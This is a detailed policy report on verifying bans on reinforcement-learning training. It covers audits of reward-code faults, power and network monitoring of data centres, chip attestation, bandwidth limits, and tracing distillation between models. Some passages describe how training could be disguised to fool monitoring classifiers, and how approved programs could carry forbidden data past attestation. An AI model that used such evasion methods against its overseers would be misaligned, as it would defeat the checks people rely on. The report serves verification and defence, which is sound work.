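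The table applies the sampling formula to these faults. It gives the number of randomly chosen episodes an auditor would have had to examine for a 95% chance of including at least one affected episode.

| Case | Share of episodes exposed | Episodes to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | 110 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5%, if this is a share of the whole run | 199 |
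| Anthropic's target | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% | More than 30,000 |

Redwood Research estimates, less formally, that 100 random samples would probably have exposed the 8% fault. The person examining them would need to see exactly what the reward code received and know that it was not supposed to include reasoning text. Redwood thinks finding the fault in the earlier Claude models should have taken someone a few hours.

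Redwood suggests an automatic test for rarer faults. The auditor takes a recorded attempt, changes only the reasoning, and reruns the reward code. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward depends on text that it was meant to ignore. The test can be repeated on tens of thousands of attempts, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the code. The same approach would work for other rules on what a reward may depend on. It requires working reward code and complete rollout logs, which is a good reason to make developers keep both.

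Outside checking has been limited. METR helped to clarify what had happened with Opus 4. It also assessed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, which it received on 3 March 2026 (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the 8% fault in April. Redwood read a draft of OpenAI's account, discussed it with OpenAI staff, and persuaded the company to add answers to Redwood's most important questions. These reviews covered what the companies had written, with some access to the people who wrote it, and fell far short of replaying a training run.

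Redwood Research broadly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the accident had probably done little harm. But it said the evidence would absolutely not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to look good. OpenAI had left out, among other facts, how much computation the RL run used, which it treats as commercially sensitive. A treaty inspector would routinely have to assume that the evidence had been selected in this way, and would need the computation figure before almost any other.

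The companies had no obvious reason to break this rule but still did so across several models. An agreement would therefore need to treat accidental violations differently from concealed ones, or developers would have a strong incentive not to build detectors like OpenAI's. A sincere declaration from a company's leadership is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the people signing it may not know about a violation.

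### What a true transcript leaves open

Suppose an audit goes perfectly. The developer committed to everything in advance, every replay matched, and the transcript runs without a gap from random weights to the finished model. The transcript includes a fine-tuning stage on 200 short programs. The auditor knows that these programs produced the change in the weights that the developer declared.

The transcript would be the same whether engineers wrote the programs or a model produced them as the best of 100,000 attempts. Hashing can reveal changes to a dataset after the developer commits to it, but not what happened before then. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit. The system built by Akgül and colleagues can attach a source label to each example and prove that training stayed within a quota for each label. An agreement could set the quota for a model's own scored attempts at zero, and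 the proof would then show that the developer used no examples with that label. However, the proof would not show that the labels were accurate, because the developer writes them.

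## Monitoring and attestation at the chips

Developers write their own training transcripts and label their own data, but measurements at the chips can give a verifier independent evidence. The simplest evidence is a reading from a meter on the building's power cable, and the most detailed is a signed report from a chip about the program it loaded. The cruder measurements are closer to practical use, but a verifier would struggle to recognise RL from them because much of an RL run looks like serving a model to customers.

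### Why RL looks like serving users

In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step. They calculate at high power, draw less while they exchange results, and start again. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by around 30% during each exchange. Because the chips do this together, the cycle is visible in the power use of the whole building.

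Serving users does not produce this regular rhythm in power use. A chip processes each prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation, then generates the answer token by token at lower power. Requests start and finish at different times, so the peaks tend to even out. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3% of the power capacity spare, while serving left about 21%.

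RL mixes the two, since some chips generate attempts and the same chips or others update the weights. If chips reach 50% of peak speed in training and 10% in generation, as in the earlier chip-hour estimates, generation takes about five-eighths of the chip time. The generating chips also need new weights at intervals. DeepSeek generated 650 batches of attempts for R1-Zero in 198 hours, so it would have refreshed those weights about every 18 minutes. Between refreshes, a chip generating attempts does the same kind of work as one serving customers.

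The chips that update the weights are no easier to identify, because their arithmetic is almost the same as in supervised fine-tuning. A verifier who classified every chip correctly would therefore see some chips serving a model and others fine-tuning one, which is normal at any AI company.

### Experiments on recognising workloads

Researchers have worked on the simpler problem of telling training from other computing work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. It used records from a research computing centre, where nobody was trying to disguise their work.

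*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud companies whose customers might disguise training or split it into smaller jobs. The rule sets thresholds for a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as "potentially training", which can trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. They did not test this in an experiment, so they give no accuracy figure.

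The rule would be too imprecise for RL. Seferis and Fist suggest a first threshold of 10^24 operations to enforce a limit of 10^26. A thousand H100s at full theoretical speed would pass that threshold in 12 days, whatever they were doing, so the rule would also flag large serving jobs. R1-Zero's chips could have done at most about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, so only the training run's speed or bandwidth could have raised a flag. Seferis and Fist also concede that their method fails if parallel jobs can train almost independently, which is roughly how the K2 Team trained its five RL experts.

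Three newer studies tested classifiers against deliberate deception. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked.

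The chip's operator normally controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them, so the results assume hardware protection that doesn't yet exist. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping an external probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Training stood out mainly because each weight update leaves a distinctive trace in the power draw.

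Kimpson and colleagues studied a single power meter for the whole facility, which would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Their detector tracks the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down, using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, and needs only two power readings a second. All their evidence comes from simulation.

| Study | Result on the main test | Result on disguised training |
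|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy over all recordings, including disguised ones | 43–87% on the hardest disguises that the classifier had not seen before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% on three of four unseen disguises; 48–88% on the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day under the best disguise, with 0.1% false alarms |

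These are good results for detecting training, and better than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024. They thought classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. But none of the three studies lists an RL run among its tests.

Results would probably be worse on RL. Every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp included at least one complete update to the weights. R1-Zero's updates came every 69 seconds on average, so a five-second recording at a random moment would have had at most a 7% chance of including one. Continuous recording would solve this for the chips that do the updates, but not for chips that only generate attempts. The facility meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself. Kimpson and colleagues note that bulk evaluation, in which a company runs a model through thousands of test questions, might produce a similar rhythm.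 Generating attempts for RL is nearly the same activity, so the two would be hard to distinguish with the meter.

False alarms would be a problem too. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. If it ran every 30 seconds, it would raise 88 false alarms a day for each chip serving customers. A verifier would have to combine many readings before acting.

Disguises also make training less efficient, which deters large runs much more than small ones. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguises required 93% to 267% more computation for the same result. Few companies would accept that for a frontier pretraining run. But an RL run like R1-Zero could double from 101,000 to 202,000 chip-hours and still use only about 0.1% of the chip-hours that 100,000 chips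 provide in a quarter.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference (running a finished model) may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. It is already a poor boundary for a rule on reinforcement learning (RL). A verifier might do better to ask the developer to demonstrate its normal serving, evaluation and permitted training, and then calibrate a classifier on those examples. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that temporary access to the code would make classification more feasible.

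### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could instead make large training runs impractical by restricting communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Text needs little bandwidth, so each group could still serve customers. Training one large model across many groups would be extremely slow, because the groups would have to keep exchanging gradients. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

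RL needs much less communication than pretraining, as Prime Intellect showed in 2025 by using it to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers in many places. A central group of chips updated the weights and sent them out, while the other computers generated attempts and sent back the text. The attempts could come from slightly outdated weights, so the computers didn't have to stay synchronized.

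At two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up 64 gigabytes. In ordinary synchronised pretraining, each group would exchange roughly that much data at every step, or about 512 gigabits per second if a step takes one second. Distributed RL sends out the same 64 gigabytes only when the generating computers need new weights. If that happened every 18 minutes, as it would have for R1-Zero, each site would need about 0.5 gigabits per second, roughly a thousandth as much. The text sent back is smaller still, at about 0.3 gigabytes for a batch of 8,192 attempts, assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt and four bytes per token.

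A strict limit would still hinder this kind of RL. If each of 128 chips generated 1,000 tokens per second, the group would send out about 4 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 megabits per second would leave room for serving text. But at that limit, a new set of weights would take 14 hours to arrive, and 650 refreshes would take more than a year. A service that accepts video would need a much higher limit on incoming data, which would weaken the check.

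Bandwidth limits are a strong control on frontier pretraining but a weak one on RL that starts from an existing model, because that RL can fit inside one group of chips. At the pace DeepSeek achieved, a group of 128 chips could repeat R1-Zero in 33 days without sending any weights outside it. A pretraining run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same chips about 50 years at half their peak speed.

Smaller groups would help, since 16 chips would take 264 days, as estimated earlier. However, they would make it harder to serve the largest models efficiently, and the permitted pretraining runs would need an exemption from the limit.

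### Network taps and sealed records

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, of which the technical ones are features built into the chips, network taps, and sensors for physical quantities such as power. Of the devices outside the chips, taps could reveal the most about RL because they show where data goes.

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, distinguishes three networks in an AI data centre:

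- The external network carries instructions, training scripts, users' prompts and the model's answers.
- The storage network shows which datasets the chips read and which weights they load or save.
- The compute network carries gradients and other intermediate results between chips.

In principle, this evidence could distinguish RL from serving customers. Answers to customers leave the building, while attempts generated for RL go to the machines that update the weights, which send new weights back. A verifier who could follow both flows would see the loop that defines RL. But the taps would have to cover the connections between generation and training, which may lie inside the data centre, where traffic is heaviest.

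Companies would not let a foreign inspector read this traffic. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose to give the verifier only cryptographic hashes of it. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a larger design around the same idea, and posted a working draft on the forum LessWrong for criticism. It would work roughly as follows:

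1. Optical splitters send a copy of the light in each monitored fibre to the verifier's tap.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic, signs them and sends them to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or enough information to recreate it. It also gets a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that no secrets leave.
3. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
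4. The prover feeds the data into a sealed facility on its own premises. Computers there check that the data match the hashes, and can repeat the declared computation.
5. Each side uses its own equipment for these checks and compares the results. The facility then releases a short answer in an agreed format, such as whether the sample complied.

In the LessWrong draft's design, the only parts that both governments must inspect are simple physical components such as optical splitters, so they never have to trust the same complex chip. Cankaya points out that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could trust for nuclear inspections, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

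Because the prover stores the original data, a verifier can also re-examine old records with better software or new questions. To check a rule on RL, the software could search for many attempts at the same task, followed by training on some of them. Repeated prompts alone would be weak evidence, because companies also repeat prompts in evaluations. The verifier would need the storage records to see what happened to the answers.

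Cankaya expects checks on inference to be ready before checks on training. In replies to readers of the draft, he suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training can be verified. The delay in checking training matters less for RL, because generating attempts is itself inference. For example, a random check of supposed customer requests might find programming exercises that no customer had sent.

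One reader objected that requiring exact replay of training would encourage companies to move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training.

False alarms are a more serious problem. The LessWrong draft relies on AI "inspector agents" to interpret the data, and two readers worried that these would flag so much innocent work that the verifier would learn to ignore them. The draft acknowledges part of the problem by noting that a check may fail because of a hardware fault as well as cheating. It calls for an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses progressively more information until the cause is clear, but does not specify the steps.

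Sealed records also do not establish whether a declared activity was allowed. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly set that question aside and offer their hashes as raw evidence for whoever must answer it.

### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation gives more direct evidence about a program than traffic or power use. In a typical arrangement, it has four steps:

1. **Secure boot.** When the machine starts, a permanent piece of code checks the signature on the first software it loads, and refuses to run anything unsigned. Each piece of software then checks the next.
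2. **Measurement.** Before a program runs, the system calculates a hash of its code and stores the result where the program can't change it.
3. **Signature.** The verifier sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs this number and the stored hash with a secret key that should never leave it. The random number prevents the prover from sending an old report again.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine device, then looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.

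Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption, so that even the owner of a machine can't read the data it is processing. Nvidia already offers it on its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to run code that both parties have approved, without letting either see the other's secrets. But researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in secure hardware, and a government that controls the building where the chips are housed has plenty of time and physical access to look for more.

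Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, the whitelist of training techniques could become a list of hashes of approved code. This would identify the code precisely, but any edit would change the hash and require new approval from both countries. More practically, the countries might approve a stable core program and let the developer vary its settings within limits, provided the signed report included the settings.

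Attestation of complete AI workloads is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to establish what code a workload runs, and where its model and data are, when the operator may be trying to hide this information. They also want a way to confirm that a manufactured chip matches its published design. Without one, a verifier has to trust the manufacturer, which may be based in the country under inspection.

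### An approved program with forbidden data

Suppose these problems are solved. The parties have banned training on model-written attempts selected by an outcome score, and have approved a program for supervised fine-tuning that contains no reward code and weights every example equally. Engineers from both governments have read the program and put its hash on the list.

A developer has its model write 1,000 solutions to programming exercises, runs the tests, and keeps the 200 solutions that pass. It then uses an approved program to fine-tune the model on those 200, and the chips correctly report that they ran that program unaltered. The program that generated the solutions was also approved, because the developer uses it to serve customers. The developer has broken the agreement by completing one round of expert iteration, although every attestation was accurate.

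The verifier can close part of this gap by requiring the signed report to include hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and the finished weights. The developer then can't later claim that it used different data, and the verifier can demand the 200 solutions and examine them. But the solutions, like a true training transcript, would not show who wrote them or how many attempts failed.

A longer chain of reports would help more. The generation program could sign a record of everything it wrote, and the filtering program could report how many solutions it received and which ones it kept. The verifier could then trace the model's outputs into the dataset and the next version of the model, and count how many times the developer repeated the cycle. A complete chain would have to include ordinary processors as well as AI chips, since running tests on code doesn't require a GPU.

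Someone would still have to interpret the chain. A filter that removes programs that don't run might be routine cleaning of a pretraining dataset or the scoring step of an RL method, depending on what the developer does with the results. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking that a model was produced as claimed from checking that its code and data have the required properties. Attestation can do the first, but the second needs an inspector who knows what the rule was meant to prevent.

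### What is ready in late 2026

The most ambitious hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart describe versions that save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips it can communicate with. Some designs are also meant to use compute accounting to support claims that a chip did not perform certain operations. Verifying a ban on RL requires this kind of evidence.

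| Mechanism | State of development | Published cost or time | What it could show about RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip's own sensors | Available on Nvidia chips, without the protection against forgery that inspection needs | No measurable slowdown | That some chips are updating weights |
| External power sensors | Tests on one chip, and simulations of a whole facility | Suitable meters can be fitted to existing buildings | That some chips are updating weights |
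| Bandwidth limits | Proposal | Minor changes to existing technology | Nothing directly, though they slow RL that is spread across groups |
| Network taps | In use at stock exchanges; AI pilots still needed | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost for external links, and about 0.2–1.5% for internal optical links | Attempts and weights moving between machines |
| Confidential computing and attestation | On sale for cybersecurity, but possibly not secure enough against states | Insecure chips might need replacing | Which program ran |
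| FlexHEG | Early design | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate | Possibly that a chip performed no forbidden operations |

Cankaya estimates that tapping the external links of a $10 billion data centre would cost less than $1 million, and tapping the internal links would cost $20 million to $150 million. Copper cables inside the racks are harder to tap than optical fibre, and he expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could start manufacturing the equipment.

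Development times are less certain. Scher and Thiergart's estimate for FlexHEG dates from November 2024, and nearly a year and a half later *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the broader framework as being at an early design stage. The estimate assumed a serious effort, so this doesn't show that it was wrong. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that data-centre monitoring could be possible within a few years, on the same condition. The monitoring would use special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate computing facility that both sides have checked.

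Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the chip-based and the external layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress. Cankaya wants to begin with a demonstration on inference alone. If governments start with inference, they will be able to check the text that models generate well before they can check how developers train on that text.

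## Tracing where imitation data came from

A developer can obey a ban on large-scale RL and still give its model skills that a teacher model learned through RL, by training it on the teacher's outputs. The student model's training records would all be true, so an inspector has to trace the training text to whatever generated it.

### What a student can inherit

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration in 2025. It generated 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. None of these students had an RL stage. The table gives their scores, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, on a mathematics competition and a set of programming problems, with two other models for comparison.

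| Model | Training in reasoning | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Imitation of R1 | 28.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Imitation of R1 | 55.5% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | Imitation of R1 | 50.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Imitation of R1 | 69.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | Imitation of R1 | 70.0% | 57.5% |
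| Qwen, 32 billion | Its own RL, over 10,000 steps | 47.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | Not a reasoning model | 9.3% | 32.9% |

Of the two Qwen models with 32 billion weights, the one that only imitated R1 did far better than the one that was itself trained with RL, and came within about seven points of R1's 79.8% on AIME. A rule against RL that applied only to each model's own training would have forbidden the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

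DeepSeek doubts that distillation can replace reinforcement learning (RL) at the frontier, and expects that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. If so, distillation mostly spreads existing abilities to more models and adds little to the best ones. An agreement meant to stop anyone from building a more dangerous model could then allow more distillation than one meant to stop existing abilities from spreading.

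Much smaller datasets can also improve a model. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The Qwen model's score on the MATH500 test rose from 39.8% to 53.4%. They cut each answer off at 2,048 tokens, so the whole dataset was at most about 2 million tokens. The same Qwen model reached only 42.6% when the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

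The size of a student's gain is a poor guide to how its teacher learned. A small Llama student gained 12 points from the same Llama teacher, so that difference may not come from the RL behind GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues also set aside 5 of their 24 students because distillation had not improved them.

Such training would barely show up in compute accounting. If R1's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a student with 32 billion weights on them once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level at which the MIRI draft first requires permission. The compute-intensive part, R1's own RL, happened earlier. When the teacher belongs to another company, that company's chips also generate the examples.

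### What the public disputes established

American companies have repeatedly accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. These disputes concern terms of service rather than an agreement on training methods, but they are a fair test of what outsiders can establish when the accused developer does not share its records.

In early 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Tom's Hardware notes in *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* that OpenAI gave no detailed explanation.

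During *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. In the published paper, DeepSeek adds that it pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

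DeepSeek also ran an experiment relevant to the charge. It applied RL to a Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1. The Qwen model's pretraining data therefore could not have included o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

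The experiment is good evidence that RL can produce reasoning without another company's examples, but it doesn't establish what data R1 was trained on, and DeepSeek did not publish that data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI examples. He thought it probably hadn't needed to, because other laboratories had got good results from similar methods. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". An inspector could go further and ask for the fine-tuning data.

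OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House committee in February 2026. The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, describes Chinese companies combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". Such a pipeline would be hard to classify under almost any rule on training methods, even with full access to it.

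Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based this on internet addresses, shared payment methods, the timing of requests and other account data, some of which it says it traced to named researchers. It described this evidence but did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

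Even with perfect logs, an inspector could establish only that text left Claude and perhaps who asked for it, not that anyone trained a model on it. The closest evidence of that link is Anthropic's observation that MiniMax, while training its own model, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That pattern fits distillation well, but an inspector would still want to find Claude's text in MiniMax's dataset.

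Some of the alleged traffic was for RL rather than imitation. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, using it as a reward model for RL. It also says companies use Claude to generate tasks for RL. A developer that buys its scores from another company does part of its RL on that company's chips, so its own compute accounts would understate how much compute the RL took.

The later accusations left similar gaps. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter that Reuters saw. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. He defended distillation as common practice, which doesn't show whether Alibaba did it.

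In July, the dispute moved to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had built the model by distillation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the model was distilled from OpenAI's. OpenAI could not yet confirm the charge even though it had all its own server logs.

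*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by 30 September OpenAI was ready to accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and tied a core group to people linked with Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. OpenAI dated the campaign from July, and Kimi K3 was public by 22 July, so the finding is weak evidence that K3 itself was distilled from OpenAI's models.

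The October accusations were based on people's accounts instead of server logs. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the article cited people with direct knowledge and concerned Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. Such people could know what the companies trained on, which server logs can't show. But they are anonymous, and IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the accusations.

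In *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, Stan (2026) reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred the company's researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan describes ByteDance as the one Chinese laboratory that Anthropic did not accuse. That is consistent with the ban having worked, but verifying it would still require checking the data.

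### Identifying a teacher from its student

If a developer's records are missing or doubtful, an inspector can test the model for traces of a teacher. Comparing the student's writing with that of possible teachers to find the closest match works badly. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on text from five larger models and tried to identify each copy's teacher. Measures of overall similarity did little better than guessing.

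Grammar was more informative. The researchers reduced each text to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, and trained a simple classifier on the 50 most common sequences. It identified the correct teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. The method needs only text samples from the student and the candidate teachers. Its results can give investigators a useful lead but are far too unreliable to support an accusation.

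Rawat and colleagues get much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They put the same questions to each candidate teacher, then measure how well the student and its earlier version predict the answers. For each teacher:

score = earlier version's loss − student's loss

A high score means that training made the student better at predicting that teacher's writing. Suppose the student's loss is 0.6 on teacher A's answers and 0.5 on teacher B's. The lower loss on B's answers may only mean that B's writing is easier to predict. If the student's earlier version had losses of 0.9 and 0.6, the scores are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

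| Test by Rawat and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the teacher from four candidates | 19 of 19 students |
| Name the teacher of seven public models distilled from R1, from ten candidates | 7 of 7 |
| The same seven models, with R1's reasoning hidden from the tester | 0 of 7 |
| Decide whether the true teacher is on the list, for a new student of a familiar teacher | 82.9% correct |
| The same decision for an unfamiliar teacher | 60.5% correct, where guessing gives 50% |

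The method is therefore very good at identifying the teacher from a list of candidates that includes it, but much weaker when the true teacher may not be on the list. In tests with unfamiliar teachers, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher for 5 of 19 students after the testers removed the real one. The failure with hidden reasoning is also a serious limit, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide their models' full reasoning from users.

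An inspector would have some advantages over Rawat and colleagues. The test requires the probabilities that the student and its earlier version assign to each token, and a training transcript includes checkpoints from just before and after each fine-tuning stage. Choosing the right earlier version matters. For one student that already followed instructions, accuracy with GPT-OSS as the teacher fell from 100% to zero when the test used a plain base model for comparison.

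The most important case under an agreement may be a company distilling its own undeclared RL model into a declared one. Rawat and colleagues deliberately left close relatives of the model under test off their list of suspects, so their results don't cover this case. The inspector would also need access to the undeclared model to include it in the list.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose history is disputed. For DeepSeek-R1, it ranked o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, among the most likely sources. R1 also showed traces of the unusual characters that o1 tends to use. These results are consistent with OpenAI's 2025 claim, but the earlier version used for comparison was a much smaller DeepSeek model. Anything DeepSeek did between the two models could have contributed, including pretraining on web pages full of OpenAI's answers, so the test can't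 distinguish deliberate copying from the accidental copying that DeepSeek admits. The researchers call these results preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

Related methods address narrower questions. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but only ordinary access to the teacher. The method improved on earlier ones by 59.6% and 71.2% on two image-recognition benchmarks, and by 20% on image generation, but the paper does not test it on language models. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, a 2025 paper that Rawat and colleagues cite, describes an attempt to identify which questions a developer used to collect a teacher's answers. This could help an inspector check a declared dataset for omissions.

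### What passes between models unseen

Experiments on "subliminal learning" by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggest that inspectors cannot always avoid tracing a dataset's origin by reading it and removing anything objectionable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the lists, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, answering a question about its favourite animal with cat puns.

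Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and other researchers found it in a small Gemma model from Google. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. If so, the risk would be smaller when a developer trains all the weights.

A liking for cats is also very different from the ability to plan, so this result is not evidence that lists of numbers can transmit skills learned through RL. It does mean that which model wrote a dataset can matter even when the text looks harmless, and an inspector can identify that model only from records or by testing the student model.

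### What a data audit would need

Existing disclosures name some sources of synthetic data, but an inspector would need an entry for each dataset that can be checked against something else. A workable record might contain the following:

| What the developer records | What the inspector compares it with |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the text: employees, contractors, the public web, or a model identified by a hash of its weights | Contracts, collection logs and teacher-tracing tests |
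| Every model that rewrote, translated or graded the text | Data-processing code, and bills from outside AI services |
| The prompts, the number of outputs requested and the rule for keeping some of them | Generation logs, at the developer or its supplier |
| The training history of every model named | That model's own transcript |

The second row matters because a developer may have one model write an answer and another rephrase it. Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify as the teacher.

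An inspector could also compare Anthropic's logs of Claude's outputs with the training data of the companies it accuses, working inside a sealed facility and using hashes to find exact copies and looser comparisons to find edited text. No outsider has made this comparison. A match would settle most of what the public evidence leaves open. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a commercial reason to cooperate.

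This would not work for teacher models with public weights, because anyone can run them privately and no supplier keeps a log. Scientific American reports that people had downloaded one such model, R1, from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025.

The last row of the table is the most demanding. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, one of the public models that Rawat and colleagues tested, is a programming model based on one of Alibaba's. Its developers fine-tuned it on questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and answers from several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Alibaba model. An inspector would need records from at least three companies in two countries to establish how much RL lies behind this small model, and the models that supplied its training data may themselves have been trained on other models' outputs.

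Text from the web needs a separate rule, because no developer can name the author of every page. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If other models wrote 0.1% of that, it would be 14.8 billion tokens, about 7,000 times the size of the dataset that raised the small Qwen model's score by 13.6 points. Such text probably has much less effect per token when it is mixed thinly into pretraining, but a strict ban on it would put every recent model in breach.

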